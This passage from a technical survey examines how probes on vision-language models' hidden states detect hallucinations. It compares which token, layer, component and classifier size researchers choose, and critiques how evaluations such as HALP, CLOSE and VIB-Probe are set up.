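The query token is clearly the best token to read for seven of the eight models. One would expect a large gap, because it is the only token of the three that comes after the question.

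Unlike the other models, FastVLM-7B scores worst at the query token. Kogilathota and colleagues suggest that it may integrate image and text more weakly. I'm not sure that explains the result.

The final state at the query token produces the first word of the answer, so it has to contain whatever the model has computed about the image and the question by then. FastVLM's hallucination rates are also ordinary. An extraction error, such as reading the wrong position, could produce the same pattern.

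The scores for image features also vary a lot, from 0.61 for LLaVA-Next to 0.79 for Qwen2.5-VL. Kogilathota and colleagues propose that some models' failures of perception are already detectable in the image encoder, while other models go wrong later, when they combine image and text. The probe may also be picking up differences between benchmarks. A chart from MathVista looks nothing like a photograph from POPE, so if a model makes most of its errors on certain benchmarks, a probe can predict some of them from the look of the image alone.

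### What goes into the 0.87

AUROC compares random pairs of answers, and in a mixed collection many pairs contain one answer to a hard kind of question and one to an easy kind. A probe can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the kind of question. This helps less within a single error type, where the query token's mean AUROC is 0.88 for objects, 0.80 for attributes, 0.71 for relations and 0.83 for everything else. The figures for objects and attributes may be swapped, because two of the paper's tables give opposite counts for these types. The average weighted by number of questions is a little over 0.8.

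The result for relations is based on few hallucinations. About 344 of the 1,720 relation questions were in the test set, and the models hallucinated on 6% of relation questions on average, which is about 21 hallucinations per model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a rate of 0.87%, would have about three.

Results also differ by domain. A probe on the query token scores 0.86 for attribute recognition and for general visual understanding, but 0.69 for questions about knowledge and identity, such as naming a landmark or a celebrity. It scores 0.46 on temporal and video questions, slightly worse than guessing. That domain has only 170 questions, about 34 of them in the test set, which is too few to distinguish 0.46 from a modest success. Still, nothing suggests that the probe works there, and the models hallucinate most in this domain, on 47% of questions.

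A probe can use such differences in risk. Based on the sizes and average hallucination rates of the eight domains, a detector that gave every question its domain's average rate would have an AUROC of about 0.64 without reading any hidden state, not far below the 0.69 for image features. Information about the benchmark and answer format could raise the detector's AUROC further. For example, the correct answer to 731 of the questions is that the image doesn't settle the matter, and a model that seldom gives that answer will get most of them wrong.

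Another weakness of the split is that many test images probably also appeared in training with a different question. AMBER has 3,926 questions about 1,004 images, so it uses each image about four times on average, and POPE has 1,230 questions about 500 images. Kogilathota and colleagues describe balancing the split by error type, but they don't mention keeping all questions about an image on the same side.

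Training on five benchmarks and testing on the sixth would show how well the probe scores without familiar material, but the paper and its appendices don't include this test. The appendices do show that, for three of the models, the probe already scores 0.86 on the query token after the first decoder layer. By then the token has had only one round of attention to gather information from the image and the question, so the score seems more likely to come from a recognisable type of question than from a finished comparison of question and image.

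A probe can also use the model's answer as a clue. On yes/no questions, the state that the probe reads largely determines that answer. If a model's false answers are mostly "yes", the probe can raise its risk estimate whenever the model is about to answer "yes".

The probe can still help a service recognise difficult questions and send them to a stronger model, whatever makes them difficult, as long as its users ask the kinds of question that were in the training set. But 0.87 probably overestimates how well the query token separates good and bad answers to similar questions.

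### Reading the first ten answer tokens

Some answers go wrong only after the first token. In *Diverging Towards Hallucination*, Zollicoffer, Vu and Bhattarai (2025) tested whether later tokens contain information that the first one lacks. Their method, MTRE, uses the model's output scores (logits) instead of its hidden states. For each of the first ten answer tokens, it takes the logits for all of the about 32,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary.

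The model computes the first answer token's logits from the final hidden state at the query token. A linear probe on these logits, the single-token alternative to MTRE, therefore reads essentially the same point as HALP's final-layer probe.

MTRE trains a network that turns each token's logits into p, the estimated probability that the answer is truthful. It then adds up the log-odds over the first k tokens:

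Λ = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + … + ln(pₖ / (1 − pₖ)), with k at most 10

If Λ is zero or more, the answer counts as truthful. Suppose a model given a picture of three mugs writes "There are four mugs". If p is 0.6 for "There", 0.6 for "are", 0.3 for "four" and 0.2 for "mugs", the log-odds are 0.41, 0.41, −0.85 and −1.39. Their sum, Λ, is −1.42, so MTRE rejects the answer, although it would have accepted it based on the first token alone.

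The sum treats the tokens as independent evidence, but each token depends on the ones before it, and a hint that persists over five tokens is counted five times. Zollicoffer and colleagues accept this to keep the calculation manageable.

They report an average gain of 9.4 AUROC points over the linear probe on the first token, across their benchmarks and four open-weight models, most with 7 billion parameters. The gain depends heavily on the task. AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.91 when the models counted overlapping triangles, and from 0.87 to 0.92 when they counted overlapping circles. The gain was less than a point for counting the intersections of two lines, and both methods scored 0.71 for answers to MathVista questions.

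MTRE also did little better than the first token alone at telling harmful or deceptive requests from ordinary ones, where the first token reached about 0.95. That makes sense, because whether a request is harmful or deceptive is settled before the answer begins, while a wrong count may show only when the model gets to the number. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra tokens, because MTRE's network is also more flexible than a linear probe, and some of the gain may come from that.

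*EnsemHalDet* (2026) describes another answer-level design, which reads states produced as the model generates the answer. It trains separate detectors on attention outputs and hidden states, then combines their scores into one verdict. Orgad and colleagues found that probes in text-only models work best on the tokens containing the answer, which also favours waiting until the model has generated those tokens.

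### A risky question and a false object are different targets

Most HALP questions have short answers, so one score per answer loses little information. But a caption may name ten objects, and *HalluWord* points out that the same response can mix correct statements with hallucinated details.

An answer-level score doesn't identify which objects in a caption are hallucinated. In Wang and Lai's COCO test, half of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions contained at least one hallucinated object according to CHAIR, but only 14% of the object mentions were hallucinated. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 46% and 7% after the script's miscounts were removed. Even a perfect answer-level probe would therefore flag about half of all captions, and most of the objects in the flagged captions would be real.

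Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, tested HALP's design on this harder task. They had five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters describe COCO images, using the same instruction each time. They trained HALP's network on the query token and, for comparison, a linear probe on the average of the middle-layer states of the object word's first token and the three tokens before it. All mentions from each image stayed on the same side of the split. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 10% of the mentions of real objects, then counted how many hallucinated mentions it caught.

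| Model | Caught from the query token | Caught near the object word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 15% | 64% |
| InternVL3-8B | 19% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21% | 69% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 23% | 75% |

Flagging at random would catch 10%, so the query token is only slightly better than chance. The choice of layer doesn't explain this, because Hsu and colleagues caught 46% to 77% when they read the four tokens at the last layer, the same depth as HALP.

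The query-token probe fails here because it gives the mug and the spoon in a caption the same score, so its AUROC within any one caption is 0.5 by construction. In training, the same hidden state appears once with the label "real" for the mug and once with the label "hallucinated" for the spoon, so the probe can learn only that some images lead to more hallucinations than others. The instruction is also fixed, so the probe can't use differences between questions, which may have helped a lot in HALP's mixed collection.

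The states near the object word can also reflect how much of the caption the model has already written, which helps the probe because hallucinated objects tend to come late. The gap in the table is therefore not purely a gap in knowledge about the image. It shows that predicting which questions risk a hallucinated answer and finding the false object in a caption are separate tasks, and that a good score on one is no evidence of a good score on the other. Their AUROCs are not comparable, because one measures how well the probe ranks whole answers and the other how well it ranks object mentions.

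### Before the object word or on it

A mention-level probe can read the hidden state at the object's own token or at the token just before it. Duan and colleagues chose the preceding token for their detector, TruthPrInt, for two reasons. First, a probe on the object's own token might learn to recognise particular words, whereas one on the preceding token has to learn the circumstances in which hallucinations arise. Second, the model chooses the next word from the state at the preceding token, so a system can score that state and change the word immediately. Scoring the object's own token takes another step, because the model has to process the word first.

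The first reason matters for labels like CHAIR's, where a probe can learn to associate the word "orange" with hallucination. Reading one token earlier makes this harder but not impossible, because the state that produces "orange" has to make that word probable. Duan and colleagues also define the object token as the token that completes a noun. If a noun consists of several tokens, the preceding position is inside the word, and the state there already includes the start of the object's name.

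Their detector is a small network that takes the 4,096 numbers of a middle-layer state (layer 16) and passes them through layers of 128 and 64 units to a single output. They trained it for 30 epochs (passes through the data) on 80% of the collected states and kept the version that did best on the remaining 20%. Overall, it misclassified more than a fifth of cases on a balanced set. Its strength is its performance at a strict threshold, where it catches about a fifth of hallucinations and raises false alarms on only 1% of truthful cases.

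How useful that is depends on which positions the system scores. In MiniGPT-4's captions, about 5.6% of tokens are object tokens, and about 10% of those are hallucinated. Out of 10,000 tokens, then, about 560 would be object tokens, 56 of them hallucinated. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector would flag 11 hallucinated objects and 5 real ones, so about two thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it scored every token at the same false-alarm rate, it would raise about 99 false alarms, and only one alarm in ten would be correct. The system therefore has to check whether the chosen word is an object before it acts on the score, which takes no extra step because the word and the score come from the same position.

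Wang and Lai read the object's first token instead. Their CLOSE scorer reaches AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.92 with two models on COCO and AMBER. Two of the four signals that supply its training labels, visual drift and hesitation, come from the preceding token, so the design doesn't depend only on the object word itself. If the method rejects an object, it has to discard the word and resume from an earlier point, which is the extra work that Duan and colleagues wanted to avoid.

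These results don't settle which position is better, because the two detectors used different labels, different images and mostly different models. One paper also emphasises results at a strict threshold, while the other reports AUROC. Hsu and colleagues avoided choosing between the positions by averaging over four tokens that include both. For signals that describe how the model chose a word, such as its attention to the image at that moment, they read the preceding position, because the model chooses the word there.

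A mention-level probe can also read the hidden states at the image tokens. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes probes for individual tokens in the responses of Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The first version was linear and read only the response tokens. A later version performed much better. It also averaged the states at the image tokens into a smaller set of vectors and used attention to draw on them for each response token. The later probe was also a more powerful classifier, so some of the improvement may not come from the image tokens. The result is still consistent with the idea that the state at a word keeps only part of the visual information held elsewhere in the model.

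## Which layer and which component carry the signal

After choosing a token, the researcher has to choose a layer. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, produces 36 hidden states for every token, one after each layer, and researchers usually find the best one by trying them all.

### How a layer sweep works

In a layer sweep, the researcher runs the vision-language model over the data once and saves the chosen token's hidden state after every layer. For 10,000 examples on Qwen3-VL-8B, the saved states take up about 3 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. The researcher then trains one probe per layer, using the same labels, training examples and settings each time, and scores all 36 on the same held-out examples. Since only the layer varies, a higher AUROC should mean a probe can read the label more easily from that layer. Showing that the model itself uses that information requires an intervention. Models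 differ in their number of layers, so results are easier to compare by relative depth, where layer 18 of 36 is 0.5.

The best score in a sweep is biased upward if the researcher picks the layer on the same examples used to report the result. Suppose all 36 probes have a true AUROC of 0.80, and sampling error shifts each measured score by about 0.02. If these errors were independent, the highest score would average about 0.84, even though all the layers are equally good. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so their probes make similar errors and the real inflation is smaller. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the layer on a development set and reporting the score on other images.

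Wang and Lai did this for CLOSE's main COCO results. They also switched layers only if the new layer won at least 19 of 20 paired comparisons on both COCO and AMBER. Kogilathota and colleagues describe only a training set and a validation set for HALP. Their headline AUROC of 0.93 for Phi-4-VL and Molmo comes from whichever layer scored best on the validation set, while the final layer gives 0.90 and 0.92, respectively. Because they chose from only five depths, this selection probably inflates the AUROC by about 0.01 at most.

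### HALP's and CLOSE's curves

HALP's probes read five depths. These are the AUROCs at the query token:

| Model | First | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Phi-4-VL-5.6B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
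| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| FastVLM-7B | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Mean | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Only Gemma scores highest at the last layer. Four models peak at three quarters of the depth, and Molmo and Llama peak at half. FastVLM is the exception at this token, peaking at the first depth. Six of the eight models make most of their improvement by half depth and change little after that. Qwen2.5-VL-7B makes most of its improvement between half and three quarters of the depth.

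Probes on SmolVLM2 and LLaVA-Next perform at chance at the earliest layer. This would happen if their prompts always end with the same template token and the hidden state at that token does not yet contain any information from the question. The paper labels this depth layer 1 in its text and layer 0 in its tables, so the state may even come from before the first attention step.

For CLOSE, Wang and Lai tested linear probes trained on real labels at every layer, using the first token of each object mention. The best layer was 15 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 19 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B, 18 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 13 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B. These layers are between 41% and 64% of the way through their models.

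These peaks are only slightly higher than the scores at other layers. On COCO captions from Qwen3-VL-8B, the AUROC is 0.898 at layer 4, 0.921 at layer 12, 0.929 at layer 20, 0.921 at layer 28 and 0.906 at layer 36. Layer 4 probably scores this high because a probe on an object's first token can learn which words are often hallucinated. This is supported by a two-dimensional map of the states, where layer 4 states cluster by object category, while at layers 20 and 28 the hallucinated mentions form small groups beside real mentions of the same category. If so, the middle layers add about 0.03 AUROC to what a probe can get largely from the word.

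Duan and colleagues used layer 16 for TruthPrInt. That layer is within CLOSE's range, but a result from one layer isn't enough to tell whether another would have done better.

### Token, task or model

HALP's probes mostly do best three quarters of the way through the model, and CLOSE's nearer the middle. The two papers probe different tokens and use different tasks, labels and classifiers. The only model they share is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where HALP's best layer is 21, three quarters of the way through, and CLOSE's is 18. HALP didn't test any layer between 14 and 21, so it would have missed a peak at 18, and the two papers may not disagree about this model.

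How a probe's score changes with depth depends on which token it reads. HALP tested the last image token and the query token with the same models, questions and labels. Only the query token can gain information about the question from extra layers. In SmolVLM2, the image token scores 0.68 or 0.69 at every depth, while the query token climbs from 0.50 to 0.93. In Gemma, the image token falls from 0.67 at a quarter of the depth to 0.60 at the last layer, while the query token keeps improving.

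The table is only weak evidence that Molmo peaks at an earlier depth than Gemma. From half depth to the last layer, Gemma's AUROC rises by 0.010 and Molmo's falls by 0.017. Each model's test set contains only about 220 to 250 hallucinated answers, so an AUROC near 0.93 has a standard error of about 0.01. Some of that error cancels because both layers are tested on the same questions, but the results come from a single split. FastVLM's curve differs from the others by more than noise can explain.

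Results from text-only models suggest that the task also matters. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) tested probes across the layers of three Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters. At the last token before the answer, the median best layer was at 0.58 of the model's depth for trivia questions, 0.69 for school mathematics and 0.83 for medical questions. The best depth also varied with model size, from 0.68 in the smallest model to 0.83 in the largest. The number of layers between the best layer and the end varied less across model sizes, from 9 to 11. CLOSE's peaks don't fit this pattern, as they are 10 to 19 layers from the end.

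Separating these causes would require testing probes on every layer at both tokens, with the same models, images and kind of classifier. The answer may not matter much in practice for mention-level probes, since Hsu and colleagues caught about as many hallucinated mentions from the last layer as from the middle layers.

Wang and Lai recommend using a small labelled set to choose the probe's layer separately for each new model. If no labels are available, using any layer between 40% and 60% of the model's depth lowers CLOSE's AUROC by at most 0.004. The loss is small partly because self-asking makes up 70% of the weight in CLOSE's final score, so the choice of layer affects only the other 30%.

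### Why the middle layers might be best

A common explanation is that image information reaches the text positions in the middle layers. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) tested this with attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen positions at chosen layers to see how the prediction changes. In the lower-to-middle layers, general information about the whole image moves into the question's positions first, followed by information about the parts relevant to the question. The combined result then moves to the last position, where the model produces its answer. Until these steps are complete, the query token would hold little information about the relevant objects for a probe to detect.

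*VisiPruner* (2025) differs on the earliest layers, where it found no meaningful flow of information from image to text. It converted the last token's intermediate states into word probabilities and found words that name the task. For a question beginning "How many cars", the state at layer 10 decoded to "number", and for one beginning "What kind of", the state at layer 7 decoded to "type". This could explain some of HALP's high scores at early layers, because the type of question already predicts much of the hallucination risk in a dataset that mixes question types.

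CLOSE's label-free signals follow a similar order by layer depth. Image dependence, the change in a state when a grey image replaces the photograph, is nearly useless in the first few layers and improves steeply between 0.06 and 0.3 of the depth. Novelty, a state's distance from its nearest neighbours, works best between 0.34 and 0.57. Hesitation, the spread of the next-word probabilities, becomes useful only after about 0.7.

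Kogilathota and colleagues hypothesise that probe performance declines after the middle layers because late layers specialise in predicting the next word and lose other information, including signs of uncertainty. The measured losses are modest, such as from 0.93 to 0.90 in Phi-4-VL, so most of the information the probe uses is still present at the end of the network.

This hypothesis could also explain why answer-level probes might peak at later layers than mention-level ones. At the query token, late layers are still computing the start of the answer, which is what the probe classifies. At the first token of "spoon", the model has already selected the object, and late layers are computing what follows it, such as "on" or "beside". If this is right, a probe on the token before "spoon" should peak at a later layer than one on "spoon" itself. Probing every layer at both positions would test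 this.

### Comparing one layer with another

A detector can also look at how a prediction develops from layer to layer. Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation*, measured how early a model settles on the words it is about to choose from. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate hidden state as if it were the final one. This gives a probability p_ℓ(w) for every word w at layer ℓ. They then took S_K, the K most probable tokens at the last layer, and added up the probability that each earlier layer gives them:

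M_K(ℓ) = Σ p_ℓ(w), summed over the tokens w in S_K

Suppose K = 2 and the last layer's top two candidates are "mug" and "cup". If layer 20 gives them probabilities of 0.35 and 0.15, M is 0.50 at that layer, and the candidates are largely settled. At another point in the caption, the final candidates are "spoon" and "fork", and layer 20 gives them probabilities of 0.08 and 0.04. M is then only 0.12, so the candidates are settled at a later layer.

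Fazli and colleagues computed this for annotated objects in AMBER captions from the 7-billion-parameter versions of InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT. Truthful objects had a higher M than hallucinated ones, mainly in layers 20 to 30, and the gap held for K from 20 to 80. They call this a difference in commitment depth. In CLOSE, hesitation also becomes informative only in late layers.

The cause of the gap is less clear, because a word that the preceding text makes obvious should also gain probability early, whether or not the object is in the image. Truthful words and predictable words may therefore overlap. The measure also mixes timing with confidence, since a model that still spreads its probability over many words at the last layer has a lower M throughout. This effect is probably small with K at 40, because the candidates should usually hold nearly all of the final probability.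 The results are curves and histograms without an AUROC, so commitment depth is hard to compare with a probe.

*HalluShift* (2025), a detector for text-only models, uses shifts between layers as its input, on the argument that hallucinations mostly show up across several layers instead of one. Nath, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *HALLUSHIFT++*, extended it to images. They kept its 62 features and added 12: two for agreement between layers, two for how concentrated attention is, five for confidence and three for repetition. The agreement feature compares an early and a late decoder layer:

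c = (cos(h_early, h_late) + 1) / 2

Nath and colleagues expected an early and a late layer to agree less when a model hallucinates, because the visual information would be distorted as it passed through the decoder. The early layer is usually the decoder's fifth, and the late one is near the end. The first agreement feature, c, is 0.6 when the cosine similarity is 0.2. The second is 1 − c, so it adds no information.

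On COCO captions from eight models with up to 11 billion parameters, HalluShift++ reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.92, against 0.52 to 0.66 for the original. This comparison is weak evidence about layer agreement because the new version also splits each caption into objects, attributes and relations, and adds three features that describe these pieces, including their position in the caption. Without the splitting, AUROC was 0.61.

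In an analysis of the best model, the position feature had an importance of 0.21, followed by the number of pieces in the caption at 0.03 and average perplexity (a measure of the model's uncertainty) at 0.02. This may be partly because many of the other features, such as average confidence, describe the whole response. They have the same value for every object in a caption, so they can't distinguish one object from another.

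*Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* avoids choosing a single layer. Its later detector takes each layer's hidden state together with the difference from the previous layer's state, which is what that layer added. It then averages across layers using learned weights. These weights can change from one token to the next, so the detector can rely on middle layers for one word and late layers for another. This makes the classifier larger, with more parameters to fit.

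### Hidden states, head outputs and attention weights

The hidden state after a layer is a running total of what the model has written at that position so far. A detector can instead read the parts that go into it. For example, an attention head's output o is a weighted mix of value vectors v_j, which the head computes from the hidden state at each visible position j, with attention weights a_j that add up to 1:

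o = Σ a_j v_j

The layer combines the outputs of all its heads, passes them through another matrix and adds the result to the hidden state.

| Component | What it contains | Size for one token in Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | everything accumulated at this position up to this layer | 4,096 numbers per layer |
| Head output | what one head brought to this position | 128 numbers per head, 32 heads per layer |
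| Attention weights | how much one head drew on each position | one number per visible position and head |

Suppose an attention head at the word "spoon" puts 70% of its weight on an image patch that shows a knife handle. The weights show which patch the head attended to, but not what the patch contains, so they could be exactly the same if it showed a spoon. The head's output includes the patch's content, so it could differ between the two cases if the image encoder captured the difference.

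Attention weights are also awkward as probe inputs because their number grows with the text. With 250 visible positions, the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B produce 288,000 weights for a single token. Detectors therefore reduce them to summaries, such as the share that falls on the image. HalluShift++ uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all weights are equal and close to 1 when a few positions have nearly all the weight. Such summaries can change just because the caption is longer, and Chen and colleagues found that many white-box detectors rely on token position to some degree.

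Head outputs have a fixed size, but there are many more heads than layers. In the earlier example, picking the best of 1,152 equally good probes instead of 36 would raise the average top score from 0.84 to about 0.87, again assuming independent errors. *VIB-Probe* (2026) avoids having to pick a single head by using the head outputs from every layer together.

*EnsemHalDet* (Miyazato, Kitada and Harada) compares attention-head outputs with hidden states. For each answer, it averages each head's output and each layer's hidden state over all generated tokens. It then trains a separate logistic regression detector for every head and every layer, compressing the hidden states to the size of a head's output so that neither kind of detector gets a longer input. It ranks the detectors on one half of a validation set, uses the other half to choose up to ten that work well together, and tests the combination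 on separate data.

Across three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and two question sets, hidden states did better than attention-head outputs in five of six comparisons, with an average AUROC of 0.83 against 0.82. The largest gap was 0.024, while scores typically varied by 0.01 to 0.04 between runs. Selection noise may also have hurt head outputs more than hidden states, because each half of the validation set for the smaller question set contains only about 86 answers, which is very few for ranking hundreds of heads.

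In the same paper, Miyazato and colleagues rebuilt MHAD, an earlier detector that reads the first and last tokens and uses a neural network to select informative layers and neurons. With MHAD, however, the output of the attention step beat the hidden state in five of six comparisons, averaging 0.82 against 0.81. The better component therefore seems to depend on the detector. In EnsemHalDet, combining head outputs with hidden states averaged 0.82, slightly below hidden states alone.

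## From linear probes to larger detectors

After the token and layer, the remaining choice is the classifier. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in one hidden state. Larger detectors can combine those numbers nonlinearly or take input from more of the model at once. They usually score higher, but much of the gain can disappear when the linear probe is trained as carefully.

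### What a small network adds

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. The first, a, is 1 if the word is "spoon" and 0 if it is "mug". The second, b, is 1 if the photograph shows a spoon and 0 if it shows a mug. The word is hallucinated when a and b differ.

No linear probe can detect this. With any weights, the two hallucinated cases, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have the same average score as the two correct ones, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the AUROC is 0.5. A network with two hidden units can detect it. One unit computes max(0, a − b), the other computes max(0, b − a), and their sum is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match.

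If the vision-language model has already computed something like this mismatch, a linear probe can detect it and the extra units add little. In one direct test, *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues replaced a linear classifier with a two-layer network and got only a small improvement, which suggests that the model has often already done this computation.

The extra units also add many parameters. A linear probe has about 4,000, while the three-layer network in HALP has about 2.3 million. With that many, a classifier can memorise its training examples instead of learning what they have in common.

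### Compression can matter more than size

Even a linear probe can overfit. *EnsemHalDet* trained its detectors on about 3,100 answers to questions from CRAG-MM, a visual question-answering benchmark. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can almost always separate so few training answers perfectly, even if their labels are random.

Miyazato and colleagues therefore compressed the hidden states first, using principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions along which the states vary most and keeps only a state's position along those directions, here about 128 of them. It doesn't use the labels, so it can't memorise them. The AUROCs on CRAG-MM were:

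| Model | Best single layer, uncompressed | Best single layer, with PCA | Several layers combined, with PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.755 | 0.857 | 0.860 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.775 | 0.863 | 0.864 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.721 | 0.818 | 0.817 |

Compression raised AUROC by about 0.10, and combining several layers added almost nothing more. The compressed single-layer probe also did better than two older detectors with larger classifiers. SAPLMA, the three-layer network of Azaria and Mitchell, averaged 0.78 on the same data, and MIND, a four-layer network, averaged 0.80. Those detectors use different tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the classifier.

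Some of the 0.10 may come from poor tuning. All the logistic regressions used the same regularisation strength and at most 300 optimisation steps, and the uncompressed ones might have done better with other settings.

### VIB-Probe's narrow code

*VIB-Probe*, by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, builds compression into the training of a much larger detector. It works in four steps:

1. It collects the output of every attention head in every layer at one token. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, that is 32 layers × 32 heads × 128 numbers, or 131,072 numbers. The token is the last one of a short answer, or the last one of a sentence or annotated span in a longer text.
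2. An encoder network with layers of 1,024, 512 and 256 units turns these numbers into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of 256 code dimensions.
3. During training, it draws each code value at random from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. In use, it takes the mean.
4. A linear classifier turns the 256 code values into a probability of hallucination, p.

If the encoder's first layer takes all 131,072 numbers together, that layer alone has about 134 million weights. The training loss for one example with label y is:

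L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] + β · ½ Σ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − ln σᵢ² − 1)

The first term is the cross-entropy, which a linear probe also minimises. The second is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the code's distribution is from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sum runs over the 256 dimensions, and β rises to 0.0003 during training.

A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds no penalty, but it is pure noise and tells us nothing about the input. To carry information, its mean has to vary between examples or its noise has to shrink, and both add to the penalty. For μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, the penalty before weighting is ½ × (4 + 0.25 + 1.39 − 1), or 2.32. If all 256 dimensions had these values, the total weighted penalty would be 0.0003 × 256 × 2.32, or about 0.18. That is about as large as the cross-entropy for giving the true label a probability of 0.84.

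The encoder therefore keeps a detail only if the improvement in its predictions outweighs the penalty for keeping it. The style of a sentence, for example, should drop out if it doesn't help predict the label. But the penalty applies to evidence about the photograph and to shortcuts alike. If "orange" is labeled a hallucination every time it appears, keeping the word improves the predictions by much more than the penalty.

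Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on four models of about 7 billion parameters: MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL. They compared it with a simple probe on the last layer's hidden state and with DHCP, an earlier detector that reads patterns of attention between text and image. These are the mean AUROCs:

| Test | Last-layer probe | DHCP | VIB-Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 0.939 | 0.951 | 0.959 |
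| AMBER | 0.749 | 0.837 | 0.845 |
| M-HalDetect | 0.784 | 0.848 | 0.867 |
| COCO captions | 0.718 | 0.730 | 0.750 |

The gain over the simple probe is 0.10 on AMBER and 0.08 on M-HalDetect, but that probe reads only the last layer, and middle layers often do better. Against DHCP, the gain is about 0.01 on the yes/no questions and 0.02 on the longer texts.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the KL term, most of the advantage disappeared. On M-HalDetect, AUPRC fell from 0.82 to 0.72 for LLaVA-1.5, close to the simple probe's 0.70, and from 0.81 to 0.67 for Qwen2.5-VL, below the simple probe's 0.71. So a large network that reads every head gained little or nothing over the simple probe without the KL term to limit what it could learn. This fits the PCA result and makes sense given the small training sets, which were about 2,560 annotated descriptions for M-HalDetect and captions of 1,600 images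 for COCO. The ablation doesn't show whether a form of compression that takes less compute, such as PCA, would have worked as well.

The score on POPE also needs careful interpretation, because the models didn't write the answers that the detector judged. For each question, Zhang and colleagues supplied both "yes" and "no", and the detector had to tell the right answer from the wrong one. Suppose a photograph contains no spoon, and the model would correctly answer "no" if asked whether there is one. A supplied "yes" then conflicts with what the model has computed, and a detector can pick up the conflict. An AUROC of 0.96 may therefore mostly reflect how often the model would have answered correctly. It is much weaker evidence of how well the detector works on questions the model would get wrong, which are the ones a user needs it for.

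The COCO captions raise a similar problem, since LLaVA-1.5 generated all of them and the other three models only received them as input. On LLaVA-1.5, the only model judged on its own captions, VIB-Probe scored 0.752 and the simple probe 0.723. On Qwen2.5-VL, the simple probe scored slightly higher, at 0.771 to VIB-Probe's 0.768.

### Reading many tokens at once

VIB-Probe reads all layers at one token, so it misses any information in the hidden states at other tokens. An earlier detector for text-only models, from *Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025), arranges the hidden states of all layers and tokens in a grid and processes it much like an image.

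Some of the same researchers then built a detector for vision-language models. *UniProbe* (Samuel, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) reads one layer but many tokens, which it connects in a graph. The nodes are all the response tokens, plus the image patches and question tokens that receive the most attention from the response. Each node holds its token's hidden state, and an image node also holds the patch's position in the image. The edges come from the attention weights, and the graph keeps only each response token's strongest connections to image patches, question tokens and earlier response tokens.

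Three modules then process the graph in turn, and the sequence repeats several times:

- A graph network passes information along the edges, with separate learned weights for each type of node.
- A vision transformer passes information between image patches, using their positions.
- A recurrent network passes information along the response in both directions.

At the end, a linear classifier gives each response token a probability of hallucination.

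If a caption mentions a spoon but the photograph shows a knife, the strongest edge from "spoon" might lead to a patch showing the knife's handle, which looks the same as a spoon's. The graph network passes that patch's content to "spoon", but the handle alone doesn't show which utensil it belongs to. The vision transformer can then combine the handle with a neighbouring patch that shows the blade, if that patch is also in the graph. The modules alternate instead of running side by side so that the graph network can carry this combined information to "spoon" in the next round.

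Samuel and colleagues report the best results so far at finding hallucinated tokens on MHALO and HalLoc. On POPE, UniProbe reached an F1 score of 0.63, compared with 0.41 for the best earlier detector. UniProbe's score isn't comparable with VIB-Probe's AUROC on the same benchmark, because F1 depends on a threshold and on how common hallucinations are. The comparison with earlier detectors also doesn't separate the effect of the graph from that of reading the image patches directly.

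### Many small detectors

An ensemble instead combines many simple detectors. EnsemHalDet does this by stacking. It feeds the probabilities from the selected single-head and single-layer detectors into a final logistic regression, which learns how much weight to give each one.

Across three models and two question sets, stacking raised the average AUROC of head detectors from 0.78 for the best single head to 0.82. For hidden states, it raised the average only from 0.82 to 0.83, probably because the hidden states of neighbouring layers largely repeat one another, while different heads carry different information. A single classifier trained on the concatenated head outputs reached 0.77, slightly worse than the best single head. Stacking can use several heads with much less risk of overfitting because each single-head detector has only about 128 weights to fit, and combining the detectors adds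 at most ten more.

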